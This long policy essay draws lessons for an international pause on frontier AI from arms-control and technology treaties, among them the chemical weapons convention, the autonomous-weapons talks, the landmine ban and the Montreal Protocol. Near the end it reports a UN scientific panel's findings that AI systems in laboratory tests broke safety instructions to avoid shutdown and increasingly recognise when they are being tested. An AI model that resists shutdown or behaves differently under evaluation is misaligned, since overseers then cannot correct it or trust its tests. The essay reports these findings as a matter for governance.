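That inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), began work in 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. Each member starts by declaring its chemical weapons, the plants that made them and the civilian factories that handle certain dangerous chemicals. Inspectors then watch the weapons being destroyed, and at the large disposal plants they stayed on site around the clock. They also make routine visits to civilian factories. Nearly 5,000 are open to inspection, and before the pandemic the organisation planned 241 visits a year, so an average factory could expect one about every twenty years. Plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals get visits much more often.

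Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not:

1. The accuser names the site and explains its suspicion.
2. The organisation's executive council has 12 hours to stop the inspection, which takes a three-quarters majority.
3. Inspectors fly in. The host cannot refuse them, but it can keep them outside the site for up to 108 hours after they land.
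4. Once they are inside, the host may cover equipment, remove sensitive papers and log off computers, as long as it tries to show in other ways that it is complying.

These rules are a serious attempt to let inspectors find a banned weapon without learning everything else about a base. They would need rewriting for AI, because inspectors would be there to examine the computers, and a laboratory could delete a lot of data in 108 hours.

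No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever demanded a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim innocence. The threat of an inspection may still deter cheating, but nobody can tell how much.

The convention's main success is the destruction of declared weapons. Eight states together declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and the inspectorate verified the destruction of all of it. Russia, which had the most, finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last weapon in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline.

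Governments' declarations can be incomplete, as Syria's was. In August 2013 the Syrian army killed more than 1,400 people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent, by the American estimate. Facing the threat of American air strikes, President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention, declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and let other countries remove them. It later used both sarin and chlorine. The government had declared 26 sites, but inspectors came to suspect about 100 more, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026).

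A joint team from the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) blamed Syria for several chemical attacks, and in November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in the Security Council. The following June, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW itself identify those responsible for attacks. They could do this because the convention allows decisions by a two-thirds majority when consensus fails. A body monitoring an AI pause would need a similar rule to keep operating if one powerful member objected.

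In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never used before. This probably didn't trouble Assad much. Inspectors gained real access only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. In May 2026 they announced that they had found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria regained its vote in July. Sabrina Dallafior, the inspectorate's head, said in November that her teams had verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014.

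Russia's violations are on a smaller scale but worse for the treaty, because Russia is a great power that had supposedly given up its whole arsenal. In 2018 its agents poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury with Novichok, a nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. A British woman later died after handling the discarded Novichok bottle. Inspectors confirmed the poison, and a British inquiry concluded in 2025 that President Putin must have authorised the attack. The United States has also accused Russian troops of using chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, against Ukrainian soldiers. Russia denies all of this. Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats over the Salisbury attack, and in 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the inspectorate's executive council.

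### Did inspections make the difference?

The great powers had mostly stopped wanting chemical weapons before they signed the convention banning them. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive gas, the wind can blow it back, and states with nuclear weapons have a more reliable way to threaten an enemy. In 1985, eight years before the signing, Congress ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile, and in 1990 the two superpowers agreed to cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each. By Downs and colleagues' standard of depth, the convention therefore required less of Washington and Moscow than the figure of 72,000 tonnes suggests, and inspections alone may not explain why it succeeded while the biological ban, which had no inspectors, failed.

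Low military value cannot be the whole explanation either, because American planners also thought little of germ weapons. Soviet planners disagreed, and without inspections nobody could stop them from acting on that view for two decades. A government that gives up a technology it considers useless has to worry about rivals who judge it differently, and the same would apply to a pause that began because one side had lost faith in AI.

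Syria is the most informative case, since Assad clearly did want his weapons. They worked well against civilians and rebels without masks. Inspections, backed by a threat of force, removed most of his stockpile but not all of it. He continued to gas people, yet none of his later attacks killed nearly as many as the one in August 2013. This suggests that imperfect verification can reduce harm even when a government is determined to cheat.

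Inspection also works better when a weapon is needed in large quantities. An army needs tonnes of nerve agent to fight a war, and factories on that scale are hard to hide, but no inspectorate will find the few drops an assassin needs. Biological weapons are more like the assassin's few drops, because a small culture can grow into an arsenal within weeks. Inspectors would probably have done some good under the biological convention, though less than they did under the chemical one.

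### Autonomous weapons

The talks on autonomous weapons bear more directly on AI. They take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 members and decides by consensus. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* says that experts met informally from 2014 to 2016 and that governments then set up a formal group. In 2018, 26 of the 88 participants wanted a complete ban, while Russia considered existing law sufficient, Коммерсантъ reported. The 2021 review conference could agree only on ten more days of talks in 2022, according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*.

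In 2023 the members gave the group until 2026 to draft "elements of an instrument", but did not settle whether the instrument would be binding. *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports that Russian procedural objections took up more than a day of the meeting that made this decision. The annual meeting in November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*.

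Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) notes that the General Assembly, which does not need consensus, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In the consensus-based talks, 42 states said in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate, and 76 said so a year later.

The text got weaker even as it gained supporters. In September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, after Russia and the United States had insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what was removed, including references to predictability and reliability and to design and development. The references to design and development matter more for a pause, and the two governments would not accept a mention of development even in a non-binding draft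 about weapons.

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on binding rules, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* reported. About 100 countries wanted binding rules within a short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the majority's proposal shrank in the last two days:

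1. The members began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening they had alternatives on the table to both "negotiate" and "protocol".
2. On Friday afternoon the screen showed a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain.
3. Overnight this became an "instrument" with both binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about two in the morning the text still spoke of negotiating, and of prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to all three words.
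5. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

The members have until 2028 to work out this instrument by consensus, and they have left for later the question of whether it will be binding. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but news agencies give much the same account. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations.

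Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the talks, called the result a significant achievement and proof that diplomacy could still work in a divided world. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, though she admitted that Secretary-General Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and reminded governments that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that states had settled for a fourteenth year of talks. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," said Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, who also chairs the working group on biological weapons.

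The governments that resisted had legal and practical arguments as well as interests. The law of war already applies to every weapon and requires armies to distinguish civilians from soldiers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 Russia objected that the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was subjective, and the United States said that it was a new term which existing law did not require. The United States has long preferred a non-binding text that would clarify the law, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*. Compliance would also be hard to verify, since software may be the only difference between a drone that waits for a pilot's command and one that attacks on its own. This is a weaker defence of Russia's conduct, because Russia objected to the word "negotiate" and not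 to weak verification.

The talks on autonomous weapons are strong evidence for sceptics of a pause. These weapons are a narrow use of AI, the proposed rules would have left civilian AI alone, and most countries were in favour, but twelve years of talks produced only a plan for more talks.

But much of the failure came from the consensus rule, and Russia, which used it hardest, is not essential to a pause on frontier AI. Diplomats said that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks while the American delegation looked for wording that everyone could accept, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays reporting by *The Guardian*. China was among the states that said they supported a new protocol or were open to one. That may mean little, because China has in the past defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that few real ones would qualify. The American refusal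 to accept binding limits is more worrying for a pause, because changing the procedure would not remove it.

### Does it help to act early?

Campaigners now want the same convention to do what it did in October 1995, when its members agreed by consensus to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Hardly any army had them yet. A Chinese company was advertising a portable model. The Pentagon was about to produce a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, but cancelled the project that autumn. As far as anyone knows, no army has since made blinding lasers a regular weapon of war.

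Early action helped because no military plans or factories depended on blinding lasers yet. But the ban also required little sacrifice. It prohibits using and transferring the weapons but not developing them, and armies may still use lasers for aiming or for dazzling an enemy temporarily. Armies can also still shoot enemy soldiers, so they lose little by agreeing not to blind them. Since then, the convention's members have tightened their rules on mines, in 1996, and added a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions, in 2003, but they have not banned another weapon.

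An earlier attempt to ban a weapon before its use failed. In 1899 many powers, including Germany, promised in The Hague not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. In April 1915 the German army released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres, in Belgium, and argued that cylinders were not projectiles. Soon both sides were firing gas shells. The promise had come early enough, but it included no way to check compliance, and armies abandoned it once they were desperate for a way to break the stalemate in the trenches.

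Governments banned chemical weapons and landmines only after both had been used, and the victims helped build support for the bans. Before a technology has done harm, few people depend on it, but few press for a ban. Autonomous weapons have been hard to ban both early and late. In 2014 the danger seemed remote, and by 2026 armies were already trying the weapons out in several wars. Companies and governments have already built plans around frontier AI, so it is further along than blinding lasers were in 1995, but the systems that people most want to prevent do not yet exist.

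### Going ahead without the great powers

States that give up on consensus can negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In March 2026, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch chairman of the expert group on autonomous weapons, warned that some might do so if the November conference failed (Al-Monitor, 2026). Their model would be the landmine ban. In 1996, after consensus talks had produced only weak rules on mines, Canada invited willing states to negotiate a complete ban on antipersonnel mines. The negotiators allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote, and the United States failed to win the exceptions it wanted. Fourteen months after Canada's invitation, in December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

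For a long time the treaty banning antipersonnel mines worked better than a sceptic would have predicted. Members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and legal trade in them almost stopped. Recorded casualties from mines and other explosive remnants fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013. Even the United States used almost no antipersonnel mines after the Gulf War of 1991. The treaty is probably part of the reason, since American commanders had a practical reason to avoid mines when fighting alongside allies who had banned them.

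Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, left the Ottawa Convention on antipersonnel mines between December 2025 and February 2026, becoming the first states to withdraw. Poland's deputy defence minister pointed out that Russia had never accepted the ban, according to The Independent's *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*. A member of the Polish parliament argued that Ukraine's mines had slowed the Russian invasion, UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention* reports. Poland finished destroying its mines in 2016 but now plans to acquire almost 15 million, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026).

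Ukraine could not leave the same way, because a withdrawal by a state at war takes effect only when the war ends. Instead, it announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, a step that Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) calls unlawful. It has also made and used new mines. Mines and explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020.

The ban still has 162 members. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in, and Lebanon joined in May 2026 during fighting on its own territory. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that Lebanon had never produced or exported mines. It therefore gave up less by joining than Lithuania would have by staying. The departures fit the stag hunt well. States bordering a power that had never joined the ban kept to it while they thought war unlikely, and left when they became afraid.

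A pause on frontier AI would depend on the great powers far more than the landmine ban does. When Mozambique clears its mines and lays no new ones, its farmers are safer whatever Russia does. But if a hundred countries that cannot build frontier AI promise not to build it, American and Chinese laboratories will carry on as before. A treaty without the United States and China would restrain those laboratories only if some of its members supplied something the laboratories need and were prepared to withhold it. The Netherlands, for example, makes machines used to print chips.

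## Attempts to halt civilian technologies: ozone-depleting chemicals, cloning and geoengineering

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every great power has joined, has almost ended the use of ozone-depleting chemicals that companies were mass-producing at a profit. Supporters of an AI pause usually cite it first, and sceptics have to explain why it worked. Governments have also tried to halt human cloning and geoengineering, with less success. Scientists have twice asked one another to stop work without waiting for governments to act.

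### The Montreal Protocol

The main ozone-depleting chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the stratosphere and destroy ozone, which absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but world production later grew again.

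Governments opened talks through the UN's environment programme in 1981. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985 they agreed to share research and data but did not commit to any cuts. Two months later British scientists reported an ozone "hole" over Antarctica that nobody had predicted. The negotiators already had a forum and a framework, so they could move quickly to binding limits. In September 1987, before scientists had shown that CFCs caused the hole, they agreed in Montreal to halve the use of five CFCs by the end of the century.

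They have tightened the treaty repeatedly since then. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) gives the history, and these were the main steps:

| Year | What members agreed |
|---|---|
| **1987** | Rich countries halve five CFCs and freeze halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| **1990** | Rich countries end CFCs by 2000; more chemicals join the list; a fund helps poorer countries |
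| **1992** | The end date for CFCs moves up to 1996; a committee examines violations |
| **1997** | Every import and export needs a licence |
| **2016** | Members cut HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |

Poorer countries got a grace period, and had until 2010 to end CFCs.

The treaty's rules made this tightening unusually easy. A faster schedule for cutting a chemical already on the list binds every member automatically, while adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. If consensus fails, members can adopt the faster schedule by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and poor countries. In almost forty years they have never needed to vote, perhaps because a country has little reason to hold out when the others can outvote it. An AI pause would need a similar rule, so that its cap on computing power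 could fall as training methods improved.

China and India did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Both had hundreds of millions of people who might soon want refrigerators, and together they could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. Two provisions gave them reasons to join. Members stopped importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Barrett's theory implies that such penalties for non-members help a treaty grow. A fund created in 1990 also offered to pay poorer members the extra cost of switching. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

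Both tools still exist, though the fund's budget has shrunk. In November 2025 members suspended trade with North Korea in one class of chemicals, the first time they had used this penalty against a fellow member. In November 2026 they agreed on a three-year budget of $695 million for the fund, nearly half of it left over from earlier rounds, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The previous three-year budget was $965 million, and the treaty's expert panel had estimated that poorer countries needed at least $1.23 billion. The United States had objected that the panel's method exaggerated the need.

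### What happened to the ozone layer

The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh largest in 48 years of records. NOAA (2026), the American agency for the oceans and atmosphere, attributes its size to unusual weather. Paul Newman, one of the scientists involved, estimated that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 levels. The 2025 hole was among the weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency.

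Ozone levels in any single year depend heavily on the weather, so the amount of chlorine in the air is a better measure of progress. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) reports that members have phased out 99.5 per cent of the listed substances. But the chlorine entering the stratosphere fell by only 11.5 per cent from its 1993 peak to 2020, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2022). The fall is slow because CFCs last for decades, and one common type lasts for more than a century. The assessment projects that ozone will return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

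The treaty may deserve less credit than these figures suggest. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many countries cut CFCs in the late 1980s by more than the treaty then required, and would have made similar cuts out of self-interest without it. Their argument is plausible for rich countries in the early years, but it explains poorly the later cuts in China and India, which had refused to join until the terms changed. The treaty also gave companies a deadline, and they invested in substitutes because they knew their competitors faced the same one.

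### Substitutes and the companies that sold them

The American company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, argued against regulation for years before supporting international limits in 1986. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it had a good chance of leading the market for their replacements. It also expected the United States to regulate CFCs anyway, and a treaty would at least impose the same costs on its foreign rivals. Producers have continued to support international limits. According to the lawyer Durwood Zaelke, cited in Bartels's *The Ozone Hole Is Steadily Shrinking because of Global Efforts*, President Trump signed legislation during his first term bringing the United States into line with the 2016 amendment because industry groups requested it.

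The American government had an even simpler reason to agree. Its environment agency estimated that the 1987 cuts would cost the country about $21 billion and bring benefits worth more than $3 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from cancer. By the same estimates, the United States would have gained over $1 trillion even if no other country had cut CFCs. The world's leading power was therefore never in a prisoner's dilemma, because cutting CFCs was its best choice whatever other countries did.

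Few people in Washington or Beijing see AI that way. Generals did not expect refrigerants to decide a war, and DuPont could stop making CFCs and still have a business. OpenAI's and Anthropic's businesses depend on developing more capable models. They could keep selling their existing models during a pause, but they have no harmless substitute for the forbidden ones. The Montreal Protocol is good evidence that a multilateral body can cause deep cuts in a profitable technology and bring in reluctant latecomers, but it gives much less reason to expect a leading power to act first.

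### How scientists traced the CFC-11

The treaty has also survived a serious violation. Members had reported an end to CFC production by the start of 2010, so scientists expected the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere to fall faster as old insulating foam, which once commonly contained the gas, leaked less each year. Instead, the fall was slowing by 2013 (NOAA, 2021). In 2018, scientists announced that the most likely explanation was that someone had started making the gas again.

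They found the source in three steps:

1. Thirteen remote stations around the world measured how fast CFC-11 was declining, which let scientists calculate total emissions.
2. Stations on Jeju Island in South Korea and Hateruma Island in Japan recorded spikes whenever polluted air blew in from the industrial regions nearby, and the spikes had grown since 2013.
3. Computer models traced the wind back from those spikes to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

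Journalists and a campaign group, the Environmental Investigation Agency, visited the region and found foam makers still using the gas. *How we traced ‘mystery emissions’ of CFCs back to eastern China*, a Dialogue Earth article by some of the scientists, says some manufacturers may have used it to avoid paying for second-generation substitutes after the first generation became scarcer in 2013, when limits on it began. The Chinese government promised a crackdown, and emissions fell quickly.

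| CFC-11 emissions, thousand tonnes a year | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| **2008–2012** | 56 | 7 |
| **2014–2017** | 70 | 15 |
| **2019** | 52 | 5 |

Eastern China accounts for about 60 per cent of the worldwide fall, give or take 30 percentage points, and nobody has located the rest. The scientists were also lucky. If the factories had been a few hundred kilometres further west or south, the two island stations would have missed them.

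This was a success for a kind of verification that states find easy to accept, since it required no inspectors on Chinese soil and revealed nothing about China except its CFC emissions. But about five years passed between the first extra emissions and the announcement. The harm from that delay was tolerable because the whole episode set back the recovery of polar ozone by at most three years. Air sampling abroad could not detect a secret AI training run, which would release no such gas.

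The Chinese government probably had little to do with the cheating. Small foam makers did it to save money, and the government gained nothing by protecting them once the world knew. Members imposed no penalty on China and did not need to. If a government were itself running a forbidden AI project, exposure alone would be much less likely to stop it.

The treaty's exemptions also allow some emissions. It does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that industrial emissions, including those from exempt uses, are delaying the ozone layer's recovery. Members discussed the exemption in November 2025 and postponed a decision (Earth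 Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025*, 2025). Drafters of an AI pause would face strong demands to exempt research, medicine and defence, and would have to guess in advance how much AI development those exemptions would let through.

### Human cloning

In 1996 Scottish scientists produced Dolly, a lamb with the same genes as an adult sheep, and governments began to fear that somebody would do the same with a person. France and Germany proposed a UN treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. Hardly any government wanted to allow cloned babies, but governments disagreed about therapeutic cloning, in which scientists make a cloned embryo for research or treatment and never let it grow into a baby.

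The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries wanted a UN treaty to ban human cloning both for research and for making babies. Britain, China and others would accept only a ban on cloning babies. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the matter, and the treaty was never adopted. In March 2005 the Assembly instead passed a declaration against "all forms of human cloning" that are incompatible with human dignity. The vote was 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005).

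The declaration is not binding, and its opponents said at once that they would ignore it. According to Scoop's *General Assembly Approves Declaration Banning All Forms Of Cloning*, the British delegate complained that the Assembly had missed its chance to ban reproductive cloning because some governments would not let others make their own choice about research. By insisting on a total ban, its supporters lost a treaty against reproductive cloning that nearly everyone would have signed. Advocates of an AI pause could make the same mistake, because some of them want to stop only superintelligence and others want to stop much more.

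Still, nobody has shown that they have cloned a human being. Clonaid, a company linked to a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created humanity, claimed in 2002 to have done so but never produced the child or any proof. The UN declaration cannot be the reason for this restraint, since it came nine years after Dolly's birth and changed no government's policy.

National laws explain some of the restraint on reproductive cloning. Dozens of countries forbid it, and a 1998 Council of Europe agreement binds the European states that ratified it, but the United States has no federal ban. Professional norms also matter, because a doctor who cloned a patient would probably lose their career and funding. But such norms do not stop everyone. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls before birth, despite a similar consensus against doing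 so, and he went to prison for it.

Weak demand and the danger of the procedure probably best explain the absence of cloned people. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts. When a Chinese team cloned monkeys in 2018, it implanted 79 embryos and got two healthy animals. Infertile couples have safer choices, such as donated eggs or sperm, and anyone hoping to copy a person they knew would get a new baby instead. Pet cloning does have customers, and companies will clone a dog for about $50,000. AI also has plenty of customers, so the absence of cloned people is poor evidence that disapproval could restrain AI.

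### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, usually to counteract global warming. Proposals include spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere and adding iron to the sea so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide. In 2010 the members of the UN's biodiversity convention asked governments to make sure that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity took place until there was scientific evidence to justify it, except for small, controlled studies. Campaigners call this a moratorium, but it has no legal force, and the United States has never joined the convention.

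The members of two treaties on dumping waste at sea went further in 2008 by deciding that ocean fertilisation should go ahead only as legitimate research, and in 2010 they agreed on how to judge whether a project qualified, according to IMO's *Marine geoengineering*. Despite these decisions, an American businessman, Russ George, put about 100 tonnes of iron compounds into the Pacific off Canada in 2012 with money from a local Indigenous village. The following year the members of the newer treaty, the London Protocol, adopted an amendment that would make the rule binding and let them extend it to other kinds of marine geoengineering.

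The amendment is still not in force. Two-thirds of the members have to accept it, which meant 29 of 43 in 2013 (PortNews, 2013), and the number needed has grown as more countries have joined. Britain was the first to accept, and few have followed. At their 2025 meeting, members were still drawing up a plan to get more ratifications. Meanwhile, OSPAR (2026), the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, describes marine geoengineering as a rapidly evolving field. Slow ratification has also held up the nuclear test ban, but here the delay comes from most governments having more urgent things to do, rather than from a dispute between great powers.

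Governments at the UN Environment Assembly have twice failed to agree even to study geoengineering. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed a UN assessment, but withdrew the proposal after the United States and Saudi Arabia objected. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group. African countries wanted a commitment not to use solar geoengineering at all, others opposed any step toward such a commitment, and Switzerland withdrew that proposal too.

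The ozone treaty's scientists, an existing body with a narrow technical task, supplied shared facts about geoengineering that a political assembly could not agree to ask for. They studied it because particles in the stratosphere could damage ozone. In their 2022 assessment, they warned that spraying might deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and delay its recovery. SilverLining's *Updates from 35th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (MOP35)* (2023) describes how the treaty's members discussed what the next assessment should cover. That assessment, due in 2026, takes up the subject again.

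Nobody has yet tried to cool the planet on a large scale. The UN decisions give opponents something to cite, but they mostly reflect caution that had other causes. The side effects are uncertain, the public is suspicious and no government has been ready to pay. Harvard researchers abandoned a small balloon experiment in 2024, three years after Indigenous Saami leaders in Sweden objected to a test flight. Investors may expect this to change, since Stardust, an American-Israeli company developing reflective particles, raised $60 million in 2025.

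Solar geoengineering could also become strategically valuable. By some estimates it would cost only a few billion dollars a year at first, so a large country suffering deadly heat could pay for it alone. The 2010 decision has never had to restrain a government that badly wanted to go ahead, whereas a pause on AI would have to do so from its first day.

### Pauses that scientists began themselves

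In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to the DNA of another. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous germ. In July 1974 Paul Berg, who had postponed one of his own experiments, and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that would add DNA from viruses that can cause tumours.

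About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and replaced the pause with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the stricter the precautions it needed, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The rules still excluded a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned them into official guidelines in 1976.

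As far as anyone knows, no civilian laboratory broke the pause. International bodies played no part in starting it. Few laboratories could do the work, most of them depended on government grants, and their scientists knew one another. The scientists gave up a few months of research and some prestige, but hardly any money, because Genentech, the first important company in the field, was only founded in 1976. The pause also came with a plan for ending it. Later experience suggested that the risks were smaller than Berg's group had feared, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years.

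The scientists' agreement did not restrain military programmes. Soviet scientists attended the meeting at Asilomar, but in the same years their government was setting up Biopreparat, partly to apply the new genetic techniques to germ weapons. A similar agreement among AI researchers might hold in laboratories that publish their work or compete for the same staff, but it would not stop a secret state project.

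A more recent appeal concerns mirror-image bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. All known organisms build proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that few natural predators could digest it, so it might spread and kill people, animals and plants. They asked colleagues not to create one and funders not to pay for it. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells and gave up that work.

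This appeal came unusually early, since the scientists thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. Heeding it would also mean giving up little. No company sells mirror bacteria, and no army is known to want them. Mirror-image molecules could serve as long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make many of them without a living mirror cell.

Biologists now disagree about how close research should come to creating a living mirror cell. A mirror version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would help chemists make drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror bacterium. The same dispute would arise over an AI pause, because a threshold low enough to be safe would also forbid systems that people want for other purposes.

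## What the United Nations has done about AI since 2023

The UN took up AI in 2023. By then ChatGPT had more than 100 million users and companies were spending billions of dollars on its successors, so a pause would have cost far more than the one biologists began in 1974. The Security Council held its first meeting on the risks of AI in July 2023. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that China worried AI would become a "runaway horse" and the United States worried about censorship and repression. Since then governments have used the UN to discuss and study AI, but not to limit it.

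### From an advisory body to a scientific panel

In October 2023 Guterres appointed 39 people to advise him on AI for a year. They included technology executives, officials and academics, from countries as politically different as the United States and Russia, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*. Their final report came out in September 2024. The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reports that their first recommendation was a scientific panel modelled on the UN's climate panel. They also considered but did not recommend, for the time being, the kind of international agency Guterres had supported the year before, with powers to verify and enforce.

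A few days later the General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text in which member states promised to cooperate more closely on AI and to set up a scientific panel and a regular dialogue. The advisers had warned that a few companies were gaining control of AI, but the Compact largely leaves out that concern, as McNeil points out in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026). The Compact is a very general norm and sets no limit on how capable an AI system may become or how fast companies may develop one.

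The United States was still leading some of this work in 2024. It proposed the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China later proposed one on helping poorer countries build and use the technology.

In August 2025 the Assembly created the two bodies by consensus. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and reports once a year, with shorter briefs in between. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and other groups. The resolution limits both to non-military AI. Because the panel cannot study military uses, it can tell governments little about one of their main reasons for racing to develop AI, and it would struggle to judge whether an army was evading a pause.

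Governments disagreed about how much control they should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the argument in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. His bloc wanted governments to have some say in how the panel worked and more say in who sat on it, but richer countries refused. The negotiators settled on a vague text that left the panel to write its own rules.

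The United States let the resolution pass in August but demanded a recorded vote in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members. The UN record shows that 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it suspected the Russian member of a conflict of interest. The other 72 countries did not vote. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. China supported the panel but asked it to concentrate on helping poorer countries.

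### The panel's first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report on 1 July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The panel (2026) found that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes the tests less trustworthy. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

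The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma." Governments need evidence before they make big decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act. This dilemma supports preparing a pause in advance, though the panel does not recommend a pause and could not, because its mandate lets it inform policy but not prescribe it.

Two of the members are from the United States, two from China and one from Russia. They serve as individuals, and none has to endorse every sentence, but they report broad agreement. The American and Chinese members have therefore accepted much the same description of the danger, though their governments have not.

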